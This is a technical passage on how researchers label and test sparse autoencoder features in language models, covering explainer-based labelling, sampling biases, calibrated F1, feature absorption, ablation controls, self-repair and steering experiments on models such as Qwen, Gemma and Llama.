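For the open form, researchers run a corpus through the language model, pass the activations at one layer through the SAE's encoder, and record how strongly each feature activates on each token. They then select passages for each feature, mark the active tokens and look for something the passages share. *DECODE* (2026) gives two examples. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" suggests the label "mathematics", and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" suggests "misspellings". The misspelt words have unrelated meanings, so a reader who looks only for topics would miss the pattern.

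An explainer makes this affordable for a whole dictionary. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an explainer would cost about $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

The explainer's evidence depends on how researchers cut and choose the passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used 40 passages for each feature, each 32 tokens long, taken from different activation levels. It predicted poor labels for features that depend on longer contexts. For instance, a feature that activates when a speaker contradicts something from a page earlier would look inexplicable in a 32-token passage.

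Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sort documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each document, with a separate band for documents where the feature is inactive. They take ten documents from across the bands and crop each to a short snippet around its strongest token. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then writes a label of at most 20 words.

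The rule for marking tokens can affect the label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) marks every token with a positive activation, while Dugan and colleagues mark tokens above 10% of the feature's highest activation anywhere. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which uses passages stored by Neuronpedia, marks tokens that reach 60% of the highest activation in the same passage.

In an invented example, a feature whose highest activation anywhere is 40 activates in one passage at 10 on "plaintiff", 5 on "motion" and 1 on "filed". The first rule marks all three words, the 10% rule marks "plaintiff" and "motion", and the 60% rule marks only "plaintiff". An explainer could reasonably write "court proceedings" under the first rule and "the word 'plaintiff'" under the 60% rule.

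### What the strongest passages hide

The simplest way to choose passages is to take those with the highest activations. *SAEVerbalizer* uses up to twelve such passages per feature. But if a feature activates on 0.1% of the tokens in a ten-million-token corpus, it has 10,000 activations, and the top twenty are 0.2% of them. A feature for legal text in general might activate most strongly on Supreme Court opinions, and a label based on the top passages would then leave out contracts.

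EleutherAI tested how the choice of passages affects labels for GPT-2 features. Llama-3 70B wrote some labels from the 10, 20 or 40 passages that activated the feature most strongly, and others from random samples of all activating passages. The labels from the strongest passages were too narrow and predicted the feature's activity less well. Part of this difference was to be expected, because the test passages also came from the whole range of activations. That is still the right test for a label meant to describe everything the feature responds to.

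EleutherAI found that passages which weakly activate a feature tend to be less closely related to its apparent subject, so a sample made up mostly of them could produce a vague label.

Activating passages alone can't show that a label is too broad, because an over-broad label fits all of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every activating passage, but it also covers "bus stop". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar problem on Neuronpedia, where the label for feature 1943 described instructions for web development, but the feature responds to code in one programming language, Dart. Another published label, "third-person singular verbs", belonged to a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

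Showing the explainer passages where the feature is inactive can help. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* supplies ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't, and asks for the most specific property that only the first group has. Random inactive documents are a weak contrast, though, because most won't contain "stop", so one inactive document about a bus stop would do more to correct the label.

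Some features probably can't be labeled from passages alone, however the passages are chosen. EleutherAI found a feature in the language model Pythia that activated on function words and punctuation marks with no apparent pattern. The explainer could label it only after seeing its logit-lens tokens, which included "her", "she" and "herself". But across features, adding such information to the prompt did not significantly improve the labels.

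Using the five tokens with the highest activations as the label takes even less compute, because it skips the explainer. Almost any feature that activates would get a label this way, whether or not the tokens are informative. These labels would have the same bias as labels from the strongest passages, and they would also lose the surrounding text, so the "don't stop" feature might be labelled just "stop".

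### Treating a feature as a classifier

The closed form treats each feature as a yes-or-no test for a category. Precision is the share of activating passages that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's passages that activate the feature. These are the specificity and sensitivity of an input claim. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

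$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of passages in the category on which the feature activates, $FP$ is the number outside the category on which it activates, and $FN$ is the number in the category on which it does not.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages are legal, and a feature activates on 60 passages, 40 of them legal. It finds 80% of the legal passages and activates on 2.1% of the other 950. If 500 of the 1,000 passages were legal and the feature's error rates stayed the same, both percentages would be unchanged.

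| Legal passages | Active and legal | Active but not legal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 400 | about 10.5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The feature is equally good at recognising legal text in both rows. Its F1 rises only because there are fewer passages on which it could activate wrongly. A program that used plain F1 to compare how well a feature matches "law" and "maritime law" would therefore tend to favour "law" because it is the more common topic.

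Calibration removes this dependence by calculating the score that the feature would get if every category were equally common. If $\pi$ is the category's share of the corpus and $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference rate, the calibrated score is

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

With a reference rate of 0.5, the feature scores 0.88 in both versions of the corpus.

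The reference rate also determines how much false positives matter. At a rate of 0.001, each false positive in the corpus with 50 legal passages counts about 53 times, and the feature's calibrated score drops to 0.07. If a stricter cut-off for counting the feature as active leaves it active on only 20 passages, all of them legal, plain F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.57, but the calibrated score rises to 0.57. A low reference rate therefore favours a cut-off that avoids false positives, even if it misses more than half of the category.

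### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, build a pipeline around this score. Their corpus comes from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects such as law, cooking and physics, where users tag their own posts. For every Gemma Scope feature in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, they calculate the share of each post's tokens on which the feature is active. They try 19 cut-offs for this share, from 5% to 95%, and keep the one with the highest calibrated F1 for each pair of feature and tag. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, because the score varies widely when positive examples are few. They then filter the pairs using an estimate of how well each feature will steer the model, and keep the 50 best.

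Jørgensen and Hansen set the reference rate at 0.001 after some trial and error. Their explanation is that users leave out relevant tags more often than they add irrelevant ones. For example, a post tagged "PhD" and "applications" might mention Europe without having the tag "Europe". A feature for Europe should activate there, but the comparison counts this as a false positive. Secondary topics probably take up fewer tokens, so penalising false positives more heavily raises the cut-off until only posts mainly about Europe count. Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a hypothesis, and they support the general effect on cut-offs with a simulation.

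To test the labels, they steered the model with each feature and scored the output on AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. In one example, they steered with a feature labelled "alcohol" and asked for the French for "good evening". The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response received an overall rating of 1.5.

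On several forums, steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, and did much better than AxBench's original result for SAEs. It still did worse overall than prompting the model to include the concept, though the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone.

This is encouraging evidence that labels based on activating text can also describe what a feature does to the output. Removing the filter for steering ability reduced performance only modestly, which eases the concern that the filter makes the result circular. Better labels explain only part of the result, because the pipeline also selects features that steer well. Its features steered better than randomly chosen ones even when both sets had their original Neuronpedia labels. It is also unclear how much calibration contributed, since plain F1 performed well too in a later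 run. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute plain F1's performance to that run's higher minimum of 50 posts per tag. They did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope features.

### The label can change with the corpus

The best-known warning about corpus probes, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), predates their use on SAEs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT and collected the ten sentences that most activated each neuron from each of four corpora: one of questions from the website Quora, two from Wikipedia and one of novels.

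The apparent label for neuron 221 depended on the corpus, though the neuron seemed easy to label from any single one. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia corpora, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, the neurons in the study had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

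Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found one in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But both also found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. A clear pattern among top-activating sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a particular concept in the model.

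Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their top sentences do too. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, which makes the top sentences resemble one another whatever the direction represents. Finally, some annotators were more inclined than others to see patterns.

They also found some directions with more consistent meanings. For each neuron, they checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as its activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus but only 1.9% across all four, which is still far above chance.

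A more varied corpus reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, to study neurons that predict particular next tokens. Each neuron's top passages came from at least two of the collections. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

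SAE features might be less vulnerable than neurons, since researchers train SAEs to separate unrelated patterns, but the choice of corpus still affects the evidence for their labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) ran four corpora through Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and found that different corpora activated different sets of features. Some features had fewer than the ten activating passages that the explainer was meant to receive. A feature can therefore have good evidence for its label in one corpus and almost none in another. This is a milder problem than neuron 221's, because missing passages don't imply that a feature would get contradictory labels.

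### Features that miss cases their label covers

A feature can also fail to activate on text that its label clearly covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one cause in *A is for Absorption* and named it feature absorption. They studied feature 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, which seemed to recognise words starting with S. It classified them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". Feature 1085 activated on "short" and its variants instead.

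The information about the first letter had moved into feature 1085. Its decoder row had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S-words, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell "short", and the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

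Absorption follows from the penalty on activity in SAE training. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The model's activation is $u$ for most S-words and $u + v$ for "short". Two features can represent this in two ways:

| | Encoder column | Decoder row | Activation on other S-words | Activation on "short" |
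| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without absorption, "starts with S" | $u$ | $u$ | 1 | 1 |
| Without absorption, "short" | $v$ | $v$ | 0 | 1 |
| With absorption, "starts with S" | $u - v$ | $u$ | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption, "short" | $v$ | $u + v$ | 0 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly. On "short", the activations add up to 2 without absorption and to 1 with it, so the penalty is smaller with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the same holds for intermediate cases. If a fraction $\delta$ of $u$ moves into the feature for "short", the average sum of the two activations is

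$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{u\text{ only}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is how often both properties occur and $p_{u\text{ only}}$ how often only "starts with S" does. With rates of 5% and 20%, full absorption reduces the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The saving might seem to come from the longer decoder row $u + v$. But if training fixed the length of every row at 1, the activation on "short" would be about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

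The researchers confirmed the mechanism by training small SAEs on artificial data. The SAE recovered four independent properties perfectly, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only with another. When the strength of the more general property varied, its feature sometimes stayed weakly active, in one case at 0.22 instead of 1. A sample of only the most strongly activating passages would miss this partial absorption, but a sample from the lower activation bands could include it.

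Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They counted a case only if none of the letter's main features activated and one other feature clearly had the largest ablation effect, so the true rate is probably higher. Their measure doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to a later position.

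*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses the features' directions instead of ablation to measure absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates its score with ten tokens that share a property. If the main feature activates on seven and other features cover the remaining three, recall is 70% and absorption is 30%.

Newer training methods have reduced absorption considerably. *C²R* (2026) reports an absorption score of about 0.20 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK, an established SAE design. An SAE that discourages overlap between features scored 0.06, as did the paper's own method at its recommended setting. A stronger setting lowered the score to 0.04, but the reconstructed activations preserved the model's output slightly less well. Rarer letters were not significantly more prone to absorption.

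Most of this evidence comes from the first letters of words, which are easy to check but not very typical of what people want to label. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for numerical quantities could stop activating on dates and percentages once those have separate features, although the label "numbers" would still look right on every passage that activates it.

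*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which an SAE represents apples, bananas and pears by one shared "fruit" direction and loses the differences between them. In its simplified model, this solution has the lower loss when the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of specific concepts active together and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each one. Labels for specific fruits would then be missing, whereas in the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the general label fails to cover some examples that it should.

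The open form can't reveal such gaps, because the explainer never sees the text on which the feature fails to activate. In the closed form, the gaps lower recall, but so does feature splitting, in which several features divide a category between them. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, one feature activates on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Each of these features needs only a narrower label, whereas an accurate label for feature 6510 would have to be "starts with S, except for 'short'", plus any other exceptions. To tell the two problems apart, researchers need to look at which features activate on the missed cases. Absorption may also explain why Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature missed some instances of "al-".

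### Concepts that the corpus lacks

Both forms work only if the corpus contains the concept that the feature responds to. The closed form also needs a category for that concept. Suppose a feature activates on numbered lists, and the categories include "law" but nothing about formatting. If most of the numbered lists are in contracts, "law" may score well. Adding recipes and instruction manuals to the corpus would expose the error, because the feature would activate on their numbered steps too.

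Jørgensen and Hansen note that if precision is high and recall low, or the reverse, the feature probably represents a broader, narrower or related concept. For example, a feature for maritime law would have high precision and low recall for "law", although absorption could produce the same result. Their minimum of 50 posts rules out labels for rare concepts, even when a suitable tag exists.

A program that picks the best available category will find one for almost any feature. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) compares the features of a Llama 3 8B SAE with the grammatical categories in a treebank, a corpus with every word tagged by part of speech. Of the SAE's 131,072 features, 130,246 activated at least once, so each of these has a best-matching part of speech, even if it responds to something unrelated to grammar, such as song titles.

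## Ablation and steering: what changes when a feature is removed or amplified

Researchers test whether a model's output depends on a feature by ablating or steering the feature and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run. The feature's token list and the text that activates it do not show this dependence.

### How ablation works

Ablating feature $i$ on a prompt takes five steps:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation $x$ at a token position.
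2. Encode $x$ into feature activations $z$, decode them into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and keep the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Set $z_i$ to zero, decode again, and add $e$ back.
4. Pass the result to the next layer and finish the forward pass.
5. Compare the logits, or the generated text, with those of the ordinary run.

Only one term of the reconstruction changes in step 3, so the new activation is

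$$x' = (\hat{x} - z_i d_i) + e = x - z_i d_i$$

Without the error term, the model would receive the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of its activation. The output would then change even if every feature were left alone, making it impossible to separate the feature's effect from that of the reconstruction error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates several features at once in the same way, by subtracting the sum of their contributions.

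The formula also shows that ablation does nothing where the feature is inactive, so the test prompts must activate it. The researcher also has to choose which token positions to ablate. A feature that is active on "Turkey" early in a sentence can influence the last word through attention, and ablating only the last position would miss this.

Mean ablation replaces $z_i$ with the feature's average activation $m_i$ instead of zero, which gives $x' = x + (m_i - z_i)\,d_i$. For most SAE features the choice hardly matters, because the mean is close to zero. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens, and averages 10 when active, has an overall mean of 0.01. But some features are almost always on. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists several in Llama Scope that are active on more than 90% of tokens, including one labelled as references to climate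 change. If such a feature averages 8 and is at 9 on some token, zero ablation removes all 9 and mean ablation removes 1. Zero ablation puts the model in a state that rarely occurs, and the result may reflect that unusual state more than the feature's usual role. A weakness of mean ablation is that the average depends on the text used to compute it. If the average is taken over contracts, mean ablation of a "legal language" feature would barely change its activation on another contract.

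### Why an ablation needs a control

Ablating almost any active feature changes the logits a little, so a measured effect needs a control to compare it with. A good control is another feature that is active at the same position and whose contribution $z_i d_i$ has about the same length. *Decodability is Not Causality* uses an equal number of random features as a control. Matching the number is not enough by itself, because most features are inactive on any given token and ablating them changes nothing. Any active feature would look important compared with those.

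Removing a long vector from a model's activations can change its output less than removing a much shorter one. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked features by how closely their activations were associated with the model's answers. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long. The 23rd-ranked feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish", so a label like "promotes 'Turkish'" would have had the wrong sign. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

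Separate ablations of every feature on every prompt are expensive, and researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient instead. If $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", then for an ablation at one position

$$\Delta F \approx -z_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla F$$

One backward pass per prompt supplies the gradient needed to estimate the effect of ablating each feature. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues found that this estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. A regression on the features' activations predicted the right sign in only 17% to 35%, probably in part because it used only the final position and so predicted no change for features active only elsewhere. But the gradient describes small changes, so it can miss a response in later layers that begins only when a large contribution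 is removed.

### When the measured effect is smaller than the predicted one

The "cold" feature from the logit-lens example has an activation of 5 and scores 0.90 for "cold" and 0 for "the". Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens predicts that ablating it will lower "cold" by $5 \times 0.90 = 4.5$ logits relative to "the". Suppose the measured fall is only 1.2. Later layers must then have given back the difference:

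$$\underbrace{-1.2}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-4.5}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{3.3}_{\text{response of later layers}}$$

The 4.5 is evidence about what the feature writes, and it supports "promotes 'cold'" as a description of the decoder row. The 1.2 is evidence about the model's behaviour, because it shows that removing the feature lowers the odds of "cold" against "the" by a factor of about 3.3, not the factor of 90 that corresponds to 4.5. Both numbers have the sign expected from the label, but the smaller one is the one to use for predicting the model's output. If the measured fall had been zero, the label would still describe the decoder row correctly but would be useless for predicting the output on this prompt. If "cold" had become more likely, then even with a convincing token list, the claim about the output would be false for this prompt.

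Gaps between direct and total effects are well documented for whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct effect of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual answers, then ablated the layer to find its total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger, because ablation also disrupts later layers that rely on the missing output. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly.

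In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was removed, and late MLP layers pushed the most likely token down less than they normally do. In the invented example, if later MLPs routinely cancel part of what the "cold" feature writes, the full 4.5 never reached the intact model's output either, and 1.2 is a fair measure of the feature's contribution. If instead another component compensates only after the ablation, 1.2 understates what the feature normally does. The total effect alone can't distinguish the two cases.

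Normalisation can also compensate for an ablation. Removing a contribution usually shortens the residual vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because the measurements were noisy enough to need capping between 0 and 100%. Zero ablation of a head could even increase the logit difference the head had helped produce.

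### Redundancy: the name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested SAE features on prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The measure was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. Each of the sixteen names had at least one feature whose activation averaged 30 to 52 when that name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name.

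On activations alone, "Mary is the answer" would be an excellent label for one of these features. Ablation partly supported such labels. Removing one of the top ten features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, and left the other prompts almost unchanged. Removing many at once did little more to the overall results:

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference, all prompts | Right name preferred |
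| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The 0.67 and the figures in the table are averages over different sets of prompts. Each feature's name is the answer in roughly one prompt in sixteen. If removing each of the top ten features, which belong to ten different names, lowered the mean by 0.67 logits on that feature's own prompts and had no effect elsewhere, the overall mean would fall by about $10 \times 0.67 / 16 = 0.42$. It fell by 0.39, so the modest decline in the table is not evidence that the features compensate for one another.

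GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" by about three logits without the Mary feature, which is the better evidence for redundancy because something else must supply that preference. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so other features probably carry information about the name too. Attention heads in later layers may also copy the name from its earlier position in the prompt, which an ablation at the last position doesn't affect.

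A small effect doesn't refute a label, because features can be redundant. Suppose two features both indicate that the answer is Mary, and later layers need only one of them. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, while ablating both ruins the answer. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The direction of the effect and the prompts on which it occurs are more informative than its size, and both support the Mary feature's label. The small effect does rule out a stronger label, such as "the feature GPT-2 relies on to choose Mary".

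The effect of ablation also depends on the prompt's wording. Munigety changed the prompts to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to", and all ten features stayed strongly active when their name was the answer. But the average drop in logits from ablating one feature shrank to 0.42, compared with 0.89 when remeasured on the original wording. For the feature that prefers "Sid", the drop shrank from 0.85 to 0.08. The claim about when these features activate therefore held up under rewording much better than the claim about how they affect the output.

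Munigety also reports that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across ten features. This result looks fragile because the most selective feature, Sid, had an effect of 0.34 in that comparison but 0.85 in the rewording test's baseline, although both used the original sentence form. With only ten features, a shift of that size could change the correlation considerably. The study also used only one small model, one small SAE and one sentence template, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold for other models.

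### Steering and the choice of strength

In its simplest form, steering changes the activation at every position to

$$x' = x + c\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

A positive coefficient $c$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Templeton and colleagues instead fixed ("clamped") the activation of a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had advised walking to a nearby grocery shop, then advised walking across a bridge to get there.

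Steering works whether or not the feature is active, so it can test an output claim on any prompt. It can also produce activations that never occur naturally. The decoder row of the "cold" feature, $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, has length 1, so $c = 5$ adds as much as a normal activation of 5. At $c = 50$ the direct effect on "cold" would be 45 logits, and the model would probably write "cold" after any prompt. Negative coefficients can also produce unnatural activations. Steering with $c = -5$ is the same as ablation where the feature is active at 5, but where the feature is inactive it is equivalent to setting the feature to −5, a value it can't take.

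Steering coefficients from different models aren't comparable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the residual vector at the layers they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore used coefficients of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively.

Researchers look for a steering strength that is large enough to change the model's output but small enough to keep it coherent. In earlier work on 29 features, Anthropic found that steering coefficients from −5 to 5 did little harm to a model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect would also pass this test. A good score shows that the model still works, but it doesn't show that steering did what the label predicts.

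### The feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer"

Researchers commonly check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the check should cover a range of strengths, several features together, and random directions of the same size. They tested instruction-tuned versions of the three models, which tend to answer questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" in a narrow, repetitive vocabulary. Qwen's answers are about consciousness and reality, while Gemma's emphasize that it is an AI. They selected features that were much more active in these answers than in recipes and repair instructions, and labelled each feature from the answers that activated it most.

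Qwen's feature 26221 was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the answers used to label it opened with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts". The steering test used eight questions about the model's identity, with twelve answers sampled for each. The last column compares the variety of words in the steered answers with that in unsteered answers.

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Relative word variety |
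| --- | --- | --- |
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 |

Suppressing the disclaimer feature has the effect expected from its label, but amplifying it does not. Amplification should keep the disclaimer rate high, yet at +500 the rate fell by more than half. Qwen described itself as deep in contemplation instead of denying that it was sentient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature behaves in ordinary text, and that amplifying the same direction produces a different style.

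Qwen is a weak example of this, as they acknowledge. By their measure, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 of the 96 unsteered ones. The original label may also have been too narrow. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the feature twice from four of the feature's top answers, and both times it described introspective self-reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. That description is already close to the contemplative style, so a better reading of the same text might have removed much of the conflict between the label and the steering results.

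The effect is cleaner in Gemma. Feature 3997 had a similar label, and steering it at −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share of answers written as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed as varied as before. Given the label, we would expect suppression to reduce disclaimers, but not to cause the shift to "we".

Two other Qwen features show why the whole range of steering strengths matters. With feature 22082, labelled as humans creating art, the share of outputs containing philosophical vocabulary rose steadily from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, as one would hope. With feature 2932, labelled as metaphysical questions, the share was about 50% both without steering and at +500, then dropped to 1.4% at +1,000. At that strength, 88.9% of the outputs were loops or jumbled words, so the drop is not evidence of a change of style.

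Standard checks can miss such breakdowns. A detector for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of the answers from feature 26221 at +500, despite their poor variety. Checking how predictable the text is to the unsteered model works even less well, because repetitive text is easier to predict than a real change of style. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features with both checks, the only feature flagged as a coherent change of style was repeating isolated words between commas. They don't estimate how common real changes of style are, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths needed to produce them.

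### Suppressing three features at once

When features are redundant, steering or ablating only one of them can fail to reveal its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore suppressed feature 26221 together with two other Qwen features, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but containing meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

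Because the three directions are nearly perpendicular, applying each at −500 gives a combined push with a length of about 955, so the fair comparison is with one feature at −1,000 rather than −500. The table also includes random directions and sets of three unrelated features, all with a push of about the same length.

| What they suppressed in Qwen | Outputs with meaningless codes | Outputs flagged as loops or too short |
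| --- | --- | --- |
| The three features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

The codes seem to be specific to these three features. The random directions produced them far less often, and at least three of their six cases were ordinary abbreviations or bracketed remarks that the detector mistook for codes. But the random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third, as much as the philosophy feature alone did, and the unrelated sets caused more loops than the original three. In Qwen, the control therefore distinguishes the kinds of damage better than the amounts.

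In Llama, at matched strength, suppressing three features damaged 20.8% of outputs on ordinary tasks and suppressing one damaged 12.5%, while suppressing random directions damaged none of 120. This is good evidence that feature directions affect the model more than random ones do. The evidence that combining features has a special effect is weaker, since 20.8% and 12.5% are statistically indistinguishable in samples of 24, and the gap between 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 in Qwen is borderline. In Gemma, amplifying three features at +200 damaged 58.3% of ordinary outputs, while amplifying one at +200 damaged none. But amplifying one at +400 damaged 38.9%, so strength probably explains some of that gap.

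Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen result shows that a large push against all three feature directions disrupts recipes. It can't establish their interpretation that the features are jointly necessary for putting real content into a text. They selected these features for being much more active in introspective answers than in recipes, so the recipes probably had little activity to remove. The philosophy feature's average activation differed by only about 12 between the two kinds of text, and unless its decoder row is very long, a coefficient of −500 pushes it far below zero. Setting the three activations to zero would better test whether the features are necessary.

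The study is also limited because its claim about changes of style depends on one clear case in Gemma and one partial case in Qwen. The labels came from the models' own answers rather than a broad corpus. The Qwen and Gemma SAEs were trained on the base models, before instruction tuning, so some features may fit the tuned models poorly. Only the Llama SAE was trained on the model it was used on, which makes the Llama comparison with random directions the most reliable of the three.

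### Layer, strength and context

Ronge and colleagues replicated the basic steering result of Templeton and colleagues on a public model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the Llama Scope SAEs. With a coefficient of 2 on layer 18's feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, it no longer named coffee as the Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also steered the output as their labels suggest.

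Other features were less dependable. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it often made the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The useful strength also varied by feature. At strength 5, a feature for the health effects of coffee made the model give coffee as the favourite drink. At 6 the model listed hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to deteriorate. Some other coffee features had no visible effect below strength 10.

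Steering also exposed labels that were wrong about context. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". Suppressing it on a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket", which suggests that the feature promotes the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Suppressing a feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about photography. In both cases, the steering result agreed with the feature's activations and contradicted its label.

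Ronge and colleagues report two further examples of unexpected steering behaviour. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as its example of a bird at every strength they tried. However, generated text shows only the word the model produced. At a coefficient of 1, "tennis" could have become many times more likely and still have been less likely than "soccer". Comparing the logits of "tennis" and "pigeon" with and without steering would have shown whether the features promote those words.

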